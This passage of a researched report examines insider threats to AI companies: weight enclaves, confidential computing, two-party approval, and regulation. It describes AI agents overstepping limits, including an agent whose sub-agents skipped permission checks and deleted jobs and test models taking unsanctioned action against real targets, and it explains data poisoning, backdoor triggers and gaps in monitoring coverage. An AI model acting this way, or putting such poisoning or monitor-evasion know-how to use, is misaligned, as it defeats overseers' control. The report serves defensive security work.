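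A limit on outgoing data low enough to stop small files containing research insights would also block researchers' ordinary results, which are just as small. A company can restrict which types of data leave and have people review them, but a reviewer may not recognise a valuable idea in a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting research insights, which means dividing the work so that few people or systems hold a complete idea. One team might know how to prepare the training data and another how to adjust the model, with only a few people knowing how the two fit together.

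This limits what one compromised employee can give away, but it hinders research much more than an egress limit does, because scientists often make progress by hearing about problems outside their own projects. At the higher levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect substantial restrictions on ordinary research practice. A company might accept those restrictions for its few most valuable methods, and accept that some of the others will leak.

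### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator with full control of the machine may then be able to read them from its memory, even if the weights are stored centrally.

Confidential computing closes much of this gap by doing the work inside a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot open. It works roughly as follows:

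1. The protected area creates an encryption key and never releases it.
2. The chip proves, with a secret built in during manufacture, that it is genuine and is running approved software.
3. The encrypted weights arrive, and the chip decrypts them only inside the protected area.
4. Approved code runs the model and returns the answer, but has no way to return the weights or the key.

The method is meant to protect against server administrators and the cloud provider's staff, who need control of the machines but not of the model. It protects less against the people who approve the code, because a flaw in that code could release what the hardware protects. It also doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model through its normal interface.

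RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. In a 2026 study by Gekker and colleagues, leaders ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and the commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. A technician with the right equipment and enough time alone with the machine might therefore still be able to extract the weights.

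A more ambitious version would keep the weights permanently inside a tamper-resistant module that could run or retrain the model but had no function for exporting it. Banks and internet authorities already protect small secret keys with similar devices. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals but knew of no working example for AI models. Gekker and colleagues' participants ranked developing it eighth in importance. Companies that want such features have to ask chip makers for them years in advance, before the chip's design is final.

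### Weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines these measures in a "weight enclave", a separate network for the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models. The enclave sits inside a larger research network that has no connection to the outside world. Training and detailed study of the weights take place in the enclave, while most other research happens outside it, where staff and AI agents can try out code more freely.

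Each enclave occupies a single building. Only tested and signed code runs there, and a physical limit on outgoing data holds even if every other defence has failed. Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted storage media under guard. At least one person from the highest of the draft's five personnel tiers must help authorise any operation on the weights.

A similar rule applies to the rooms. Only people in the top tier may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. One of them escorts everyone else, including vendors and staff in the tier below, throughout their visit, and the company logs what the visitors do. This guards against a technician alone with the machine, whom confidential computing can't yet stop, but only if the second person understands what the first is doing. For example, a guard who watches an engineer replace a circuit board may not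 know whether it was the right one.

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a bandwidth limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. They say the whole idea depends on the weights being much larger than the results researchers need to take out. This could stop being true if models become smaller without becoming less dangerous, or if AI agents produce far more output. A company can reduce the amount of data that has to leave the enclave by processing results inside it and sending out only a summary, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

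The single-building rule could hinder developers who want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Under the draft rules, much of that data would have to travel on physical media, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible and list it as an open question.

### The cost to research speed

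All these measures slow people down. Suppose a team has to make three changes to the code that reads the weights before an experiment works. If each change requires a 24-hour wait, the team loses three days, while a rival without the rule might run the same experiment in an afternoon. Some work may become impossible with existing tools. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users full access to the weights, which RAND's SL3 measures would forbid outside an isolated network.

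Delays can also damage security. Researchers with a deadline may share an account, ask for broader permissions than they need, or keep a private copy to avoid waiting, and each of these undoes one of the controls above.

RAND argues that constrained interfaces can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. For example, someone who wants to retrain a model could submit training examples and corrections and get back the results, while the system adjusts the weights internally. Suppose 300 researchers have direct access to the weights today, and such an interface would let 270 of them work without it. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one person with direct access is compromised would fall from 26 per cent to 3 per cent.

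This is convincing for routine tasks, which a company can identify in advance and make easy. It is less convincing for research that examines the weights in new ways, because the interface's designers can't have planned for it. Researchers doing this work would need an isolated room or a small output allowance, and they would lose time. Safety researchers who study the inside of models could be among the worst affected, so a company should pay for the extra staff and equipment they need.

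RAND based its claim on expert judgement, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. A company could collect better evidence by introducing one restriction at a time and recording how long approvals take, how many experiments researchers abandon, and how often they ask for exceptions. If half the requests for direct access are for the same task, the company can build a safe tool for that task and remove direct access.

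## How can one employee be prevented from altering or misusing a model?

A company can stop one employee from altering a model by requiring a second person to check every change before it reaches training or release, and by keeping a record that nobody can erase. To prevent misuse, it has to restrict and review what staff ask its most dangerous models to do. The limits on outgoing data that protect the weights hardly help with either problem, because a saboteur sends no data out and a dangerous answer may fit on one page.

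In security, confidentiality means protection against theft, and integrity means protection against tampering. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that AI companies and governments have paid too little attention to integrity. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only after a particular phrase or in a particular situation. Performance tests usually reveal sabotage, but they can easily miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger.

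### Following a change from data to release

Suppose the caller who controls Tom, the engineer with the gambling debt, asks him to alter the company's next model instead of handing over a file. The caller wants the model to write slightly insecure software for certain customers. Tom could try to arrange this at five points.

| Step | What Tom might change | Main safeguard | What could still get through |
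|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Second approval; a fingerprint of the approved data | Harmful examples that look harmless |
| Training code | The program that adjusts the weights | Independent review; signed code | A subtle fault that reviewers miss |
| Grading code | The scores that steer the model | Review by another team; reading of high-scoring answers | A bias too small to notice |
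| Evaluation | The tests, or the report on them | Separate testers with private tests | Behaviour that no test triggers |
| Release | The model or its standing instructions | A separate release officer | A model that was already corrupt |

A model first learns from a huge amount of mostly public text, which an outsider can poison by publishing web pages. The company then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private sets of examples. An attacker usually needs inside access to change these. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check the private sets less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

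When a second person approves a dataset, the company can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The training system can then reject any dataset whose hash doesn't match. Tom would have to add his examples before the approval, when a reviewer might notice them. A provenance record helps the reviewer by showing where each example came from, who edited it and, if a model wrote it, which model.

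Software filters also look for harmful examples, but an insider who knows how the filters work can write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filters between teams, so that few people understand all of them, and planting known bad examples to check that the filters still work. They accept that dividing the work lowers productivity and could make the filters worse.

**Code and grading.** Allowing only signed code to run on the machines keeps out a thief's copying tool and also stops Tom from changing the training program after its review. The grading code needs the same protection. In a common training method, software scores the model's answers and training steers the model towards higher scores, so anyone who can alter the scores can change what the model learns. A tiny scoring bonus for answers that contain insecure software would be hard to spot in the grading code,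 so someone outside the team should also read a sample of the high-scoring answers.

**Evaluation and release.** The testers should not report to the manager who wants the launch, and they should keep some tests that the training team never sees. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that questioning a model from outside will uncover a backdoor, so some testers also need to examine its internal workings. A release officer who neither trained nor tested the model then compares its hash with that of the version the testers approved. The company can repeat this comparison while the model is running to detect a later swap.

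All these checks depend on records that Tom can't edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so if anyone deletes or rewrites an entry, the hashes no longer match. The company can keep copies on write-once storage controlled by someone outside the training team.

A company could also rerun parts of the training to check whether the recorded data and code produce the recorded weights. Suppose it saves 1,000 checkpoints and reruns 20 randomly chosen intervals between them, which adds about 2 per cent to the computing. If an employee tampered with 100 intervals, the reruns have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one, but the chance is only 2 per cent if the employee tampered with a single interval.

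Rerunning a model's training is not yet a dependable way to check for tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point out that two training runs can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, which makes it hard for an auditor to rule out tampering, and that recording every step in full would take a huge amount of storage. A rerun also wouldn't reveal poisoned data in the training record, because it only checks that the training followed that record.

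### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern in August 2024 for having "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The company said that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

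According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), ByteDance issued an internal notice that November accusing the intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. A court found that he had broken his contract and awarded the company 500,000 yuan. ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

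According to Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation. In a podcast released in October 2026, he admitted using a program written by a chatbot to stop or freeze another intern's work about five times in ten days, though he denies poisoning anything. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team leader had achieved nothing.

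On the day the podcast appeared, five people published a much more serious account under their own names. They say that Tian damaged two projects between March and the end of July 2024. By their account, he altered code so that models learned in the wrong direction while the logs looked normal, and changed the order of the training data so that nobody could reproduce the faults. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that this is one side's account and that Tian had not yet answered it publicly.

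If the colleagues are right, hashes and signed code would have been the first safeguards to take effect, because the training system would have rejected the altered files. A rerun that produced a different data order would itself have been a warning. Without such checks, sabotage in a research project can be mistaken for bad luck, because experiments often fail and nobody knows how well a new method should perform.

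If Tian's account is right, hashes would not have helped, because he only stopped somebody else's programs. Separate permissions would have prevented that and much of what his colleagues allege, since an intern rarely needs to stop another person's jobs or change another project's files. On either account, the motive was a quarrel over computing time, which a manager might have settled before he acted.

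### The unauthorised change to Grok

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The company said the change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and that someone had circumvented its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

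The company promised three controls, which IT-Online listed:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every change.
2. It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch day and night for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Only the second measure could have prevented the incident. xAI already had a rule and a review process, but the live system evidently accepted a prompt that had not been through them. The technical remedy is to make that system load only prompts that a release officer has signed. The monitoring team could end a similar incident sooner. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot an odd instruction, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. An outside auditor could confirm this by comparing the hashes of the two.

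xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July, a congressional task force asked the company in a letter which of the promised checks it had introduced (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

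A changed prompt is among the easier forms of tampering to repair, because the company can restore the old text within minutes. Two people should have to approve a new prompt, but one person should be able to restore the last approved version alone, so that waiting for a second approver doesn't prolong an emergency.

### How few examples can plant a backdoor

Tom might need to alter far less training data than the size of the full dataset suggests. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the largest study of its kind to date. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones.

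The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the models' training text to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

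A second experiment is closer to what Tom could do. Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests when they included a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study was limited to a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and to models of up to 13 billion weights, which are small compared with leading models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training afterwards. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

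Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. It says attackers' main difficulty has been getting their chosen text into the training data. Both points are less reassuring when the attacker is an insider, who may be able to add examples directly and study the filters first.

If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an outsider has to get 250,000 of them into the unfiltered data for 250 to remain. An insider who can add documents after the filter needs only 250. The outsider's task may still be feasible, since Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 250,000 poisoned documents would be about 0.0003 per cent of the training text of a very large model.

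Later work has made filters look weaker. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive backdoors", which a model learns by generalising from its training examples. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the data, so a reviewer who reads every line may find nothing wrong.

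Finding the backdoor afterwards is hard too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a US intelligence research programme that began work on the problem in 2020. Methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights became much less effective on large, complex models. Methods that work backwards to find the trigger did better but need a lot of computing. Nobody has yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. A company that discovers tampering is therefore safer retraining from a signed checkpoint made before the change than trying to repair the model.

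### Hidden loyalties and senior insiders

A model with a hidden loyalty would look for ways to advance somebody's interests across many situations, rather than only responding to a trigger, and would conceal that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term form of subversion because it would be difficult to detect. They reported no actual case, and judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for it but might soon acquire them.

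An altered model could benefit a foreign state that has recruited an engineer, or one of the company's own leaders. A chief executive might want a model that secretly favours him when it advises ministers or writes other companies' software. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. The controls also have to cover junior researchers, who have less authority but work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

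Volkswagen's emissions scandal is a useful precedent. The company sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars passed because the people responsible for them had designed them to cheat it, and a company would face the same problem if its leaders corrupted a model.

A rule that exempts executives or administrators won't stop them from altering or misusing a model. Administrators should need a second person's approval to change the approval system, and the chief executive should need a second person's approval to release a model. Any emergency override should require two people from different reporting lines and automatically alert an independent director.

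A chief executive can usually dismiss an employee who refuses an order. The company can therefore require the independent directors' consent before anyone removes the release officer or the head of testing. It can also send hashes of its logs to an outside auditor every day. The hashes would reveal no secrets, but the auditor could use them later to detect whether someone had rewritten the logs. These measures make a secret change much harder, though they may fail if the directors are loyal to the executive or nobody checks the hashes.

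Executives also have a legitimate say in how a model behaves. A company may decide that its model should be cautious about elections or promote its own products, and Banerjee and Aarne note that news networks and social media platforms already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. Checking whether an instruction is secret is more practical than judging its content. Testers, directors and preferably the public should be able to read the written specification and object to what is in it, and an instruction that someone wants to keep out of the specification should not be used in training.

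### Misuse of helpful-only models

An employee can also do harm with an unaltered model, especially a helpful-only one. Besides the virology trial, Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview to study influence operations and evasion of safeguards, according to Delaney and colleagues. Making such a model refuse bad requests would defeat its purpose, so the controls have to apply to the people who use it.

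Most employees never need a version of the model with weaker safeguards. The ordinary internal version should refuse clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff, and Delaney and colleagues want companies to test whether it does. They also want companies to give regulators approximate counts of the people who can query a model, retrain it or access its weights, and of those who can use versions with weaker safeguards. A company that can't produce these counts probably doesn't know who has access. The counts should also cover retired models that are still highly capable.

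For dangerous work, a company can grant model access one project at a time. The researcher writes a short plan stating the research questions, the model needed, who will take part and where the results will go. A specialist from outside the team judges whether the work is necessary and safe, and a member of the security staff approves the access, which ends when the project does.

The plan also makes the logs easier to review, because a reviewer can check whether each conversation fits what was approved. Someone studying influence operations, for example, has no reason to ask how to grow a virus. This is simpler than searching for dangerous topics, which would flag all of a virologist's questions about viruses.

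The company should keep these records of prompts and answers on a system that the users can't edit. Reviewers can then read everything that automated monitoring flags and a random sample of the rest. If they read 5 per cent of conversations at random, and an employee has 20 forbidden conversations that the software misses, they have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The chance falls to 5 per cent if he has only one. For the few projects where a single answer could do great harm, the company can require a second specialist to sit in on the session.

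The logs are themselves dangerous because they collect the model's most harmful answers in one place. Only a few reviewers should be able to read them, and other staff should review those reviewers' access. Logging can't stop an expert from remembering what they learned during approved work, so the company should also consider whether a less capable model would be enough for the project.

### Agents acting under an employee's credentials

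An approval rule works only if the second party can refuse. An AI agent working under an employee's credentials has that employee's permissions and follows their instructions. If the agent writes a change and the employee approves it, only one party has agreed. The same is true if the employee has one agent write the change and another approve it. An outsider who takes over the employee's account also gains control of the agents, so approvals from any number of them would add no protection.

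The system should count a person and every agent acting on that person's authority as one party. Each agent needs its own identity, linked to a named employee, so that the logs show whether the employee or the agent acted. It should have only the permissions its task requires, and no power to widen them or to approve sensitive changes. The second approval for a sensitive change has to come from a different person, who confirms it on a separate device that agents can't operate.

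Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report whether their models can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and how much model-written code goes into use without human review. The amount of unreviewed code matters here because agents can produce changes much faster than people can read them. A reviewer who spends eight hours a day on 300 changes has an average of 96 seconds for each. The company can have software check routine changes and require human approval only for those that affect training data, grading, security or release.

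A second person's approval may not add an independent check if both people rely on the same model. Suppose the model has a backdoor, generates a harmful change for Tom and then labels it safe when his honest colleague uses the model to review it. Both employees would approve the change without really checking it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that staff can use one to check another's work. An AI developer could do something similar, but it may not want to send its training code to a competitor's service. It could instead run another developer's openly available model on its own machines, and have a person read the most sensitive changes without AI assistance.

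## What do AI companies do today, and what must they do by law?

Leading AI companies publish little about how they protect their models from their own staff. Anthropic has been unusually open, but it does not claim to stop insiders who can reach the systems that run its models. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but neither state sets a minimum level of protection. The European Union's code of practice includes specific measures against insiders, but it applies only to companies that sign it.

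### What five companies have published

AI companies' public statements about insider risk vary in how much evidence they provide. A company that promises to limit access to its weights is stating a policy. If it also says that a second employee must approve every request, readers can judge which thieves that control might stop. The strongest evidence comes from an outsider who has tried to defeat the control and reported the result.

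| Company | Public position | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claims to protect weights from "unsophisticated insiders" only; lists ten security controls (2026) | Policy and described controls; an outside test of how it monitors AI agents |
| OpenAI | Safeguards should withstand malicious actors inside or outside the company (2025) | Stated policy |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends security by RAND's levels; suggests safeguards for internal use where a model might undermine human control (2025) | Stated policy |
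| Meta | Only a small number of experts should have access to the most dangerous models (2025) | Stated policy |
| xAI | Claims its security can stop a motivated non-state thief (2025) | Stated claim |

The statements from the other four companies date from 2025, and later versions may go further. Google DeepMind's statement would be the easiest to check, because RAND specifies what each level includes. In the positions shown in the table, none of the five companies says how many people can copy the weights or how it vets them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they want companies to report about insiders goes beyond current industry practice.

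### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic (2026) still has on its website the non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards that it published in October 2024. The plans included simulated attacks by insiders, sweeps for listening devices, fake model weights as decoys, and an insider threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. At first, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to stop. In May 2025, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

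In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated that sophisticated insiders were out of scope, because stopping them would take more investment in security than it had made. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees a recruiter would most want. Tom, the engineer with the gambling debt, knows nothing about espionage, but he counts as a sophisticated insider if his job lets him request an hour on those systems.

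Anthropic has controls that apply to these people, but it does not claim that they would work. The ten it lists include two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, and rules that prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's control, all of which could stop an authorised employee. Hardware login keys, approved devices, hourly logins and checks on network location are mainly useful against an outsider with stolen credentials, because an insider already has the key and the laptop and works in the building.

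The company's next risk report, published in August 2026, did not change the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six. In the February list, only the entry on two-party approval had a redacted note. Readers can now tell that most of the controls have some weakness or exception, but not whether two-party approval is one of the six.

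Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up their work, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to the chief executive too, and security against theft would be roughly at RAND's security level 4 (SL4). Anthropic says any commitment it makes to these measures must depend on what its competitors do.

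Anthropic's own plans are more modest. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic (2026) wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by both people and models. By July 2027, it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements. It describes these as public goals rather than firm commitments. It also doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within the next year or two, although the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard depend on them.

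### How much internal use Anthropic monitors

Anthropic publishes figures on how it monitors its own staff's use of AI, and they show how much a described control can leave out. According to ai.rud.is, one of its automated monitors covered these shares of internal traffic in mid-2026:

| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Important actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic in which a model uses tools | 0.2% |
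| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second monitor checked all the reasoning of the most common agents. Researchers then read about 50 flagged sessions a week.

If an employee has 20 harmful conversations with a model, all in the last category, and the monitor samples each independently, the chance that it checks at least one is about 0.4 per cent. This overstates the gap, because the monitor is designed to look for misbehaving AI, and Anthropic has separate systems that look for human misuse, such as weapons work. In February, Anthropic said those systems ran on much, but not all, of its internal traffic.

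A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to get past the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This exercise is the closest thing in Anthropic's reports to an independent test of an insider control. It concerned AI agents, but a compromised employee who directs such agents could use the same vulnerabilities.

In one incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged or monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

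Contractors had even less supervision. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated Anthropic's models through outside vendors used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They generated 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Turning off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

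In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights. None of these contractors would have appeared in a count of employees with access to dangerous models, so companies need to count contractors too.

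### Estimates of the companies' security levels

Outside estimates of the companies' security are rough and rest on judgement rather than inspection. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that a fictional leading American developer would be at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. The company stood for whichever developer was ahead, so the estimate does not rate any real one.

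In its August report, Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, though it knows only its own systems from the inside. If that is right, no leading developer has reached SL4. Anthropic's public claim about its own security also falls short of SL3 on insiders, because RAND expects an SL3 system to stop a disgruntled employee and ASL-3 does not cover the employees who work closest to the weights. Its actual controls may be better than it claims.

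An audit would be better evidence. Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders who ranked audit methods for AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's security priorities. Three of the study's researchers work for Irregular, which sells such assessments to AI developers, and declared that they could benefit from the recommendation. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether this had influenced the study.

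### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws have almost the same text, and each requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Delaney and colleagues identify three duties on internal use:

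1. The company must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.
2. It must review whether its safeguards are adequate before it uses a model extensively inside the company.
3. It must report on these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 also requires the company to describe how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the organisation.

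Neither law sets a minimum standard of protection. Suppose one company publishes a plan that lets any of 200 engineers copy the model weights on their own, and it follows that plan. Another promises that two people will approve every copy, but lets managers skip the second approval when a deadline is close. The second company has broken the law, even though its protection is stronger than the first's. A cautious lawyer therefore has reason to advise a company to promise less.

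The laws still have some effect. A company that publishes a weak plan has to defend it to customers, journalists and its own staff. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company risks a penalty if it advertises controls it doesn't use. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company whose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, damage to its reputation may matter more than the fine.

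Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company that caught an employee selling weights before anyone had used them might not have to tell the state.

### What the European code adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect their models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code of practice is one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter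 on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act.

The code goes further on insiders than the American laws do. Signatories agree to protect against insider threats, which the code defines to include a model that copies itself outside its developer's systems or sabotages the developer's work. Signatories should, for example, run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. A company can use a different measure if it achieves the same purpose.

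Delaney and colleagues find the rules less clear for models that a company uses only internally. The Act does not explicitly say whether it covers them, but the code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office which security measures they have and how they have used a model to develop, oversee or test other models, so the AI Office can ask about gaps that the public cannot see.

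### What companies should tell regulators

A regulator who receives a quarterly report still needs to know what it should contain. In their IAPS guide, Delaney and colleagues propose indicators for each part of the insider problem.

| Part of the problem | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much its internal models add to public ones for biological, chemical or cyber attacks; whether they refuse harmful requests from staff |
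| Motive | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how it handles concerning behaviour and how many people it flags |
| Opportunity | Who can use, retrain or copy each model, and roughly how many people; logging and approval rules; training against manipulation and coercion; confidential channels for targeted staff; attack tests and past breaches |

The attack tests would include an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. If a change seriously undermined a company's argument that a model is safe to use internally, the company would have to send the regulator a new report within 14 days. Companies would also have to present the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain anything they left out, so that the regulator could tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

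Some of these numbers are easy to misread. A company that flagged two employees in a quarter may have a trustworthy workforce or poor detection. A company that reported 200 breaches of security rules may just be recording them more carefully than its competitors. The number of people who can copy the weights is more useful because it is less ambiguous. A regulator could compare it between companies and watch whether it rises over time.

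The indicator on confidential channels measures only whether they exist, so a company could satisfy it with an email address that nobody trusts. Besides the figures on use and job outcomes suggested earlier, a regulator could ask how many of the people who reported had already given something to a recruiter, and how quickly the company paused their access.

### Private reports and public checks

Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators information about insiders in a confidential annex, separate from the part on misbehaving AI. They argue that details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a malicious insider get around them. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, for the same reason.

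This is a good argument for hiding specific weaknesses, such as the fact that the monitor checks only one conversation in 5,000, which would help a thief. It is a weaker argument for hiding whether a company has a two-party rule, since the engineers who work under the rule already know. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with every full-time employee, so its redactions keep information from hackers and the public but do little to stop one of those employees from using it.

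If everything stays private, the public has to rely on the regulator. Delaney and colleagues accept that their reports are useful only if regulators can assess them properly. A small state office that receives several hundred pages a quarter may be unable to tell whether a well-described control is actually strong.

An independent reviewer with access to private material can partly solve this problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public documents from Anthropic and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The public learned this without seeing the documents. A similar review could cover insiders, but the published ones mostly have not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted report that Anthropic shared, but that report covered only harm caused largely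 by models and left out intentional harm by people.

Outside review also depends on someone requesting it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. Requiring insider controls to be tested every year would be more dependable.

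Companies could publish a few facts that would help the public much more than a thief:

- which kinds of insider the company claims to stop
- whether fewer than 20, 20 to 100, or more than 100 people can copy the weights, including contractors
- when an outsider last tested the controls with an ordinary employee's account, and whether the tester got the weights out
- whether the company has fixed the problems found

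The regulator and the independent tester would see the rest. Announcing a failed test at once might attract thieves, so the company could have 90 days to fix the problem before publishing the result.

### Outside evaluators as insiders

An evaluator who can test a company's controls has authorised access and is therefore also an insider. METR staff have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone trying to recruit an insider might find such people more useful than an ordinary engineer, because one person could learn about the weaknesses of several developers.

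Evaluators may also work with models that lack their usual safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times on several models with internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of the runs. Nobody suggests that the evaluators meant any harm, but a compromised evaluator with the same access could have deliberately used the models against real targets. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

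Evaluators should therefore face the same limits as employees with similar access. They can usually run their tests on the company's machines, where the limits on outgoing data still apply, and rarely need a copy of the weights. They also need a safe way to report bribes and threats. An evaluator who is being blackmailed may hesitate to tell the company he is assessing, so his own employer should receive the report and have the authority to suspend his access the same day.

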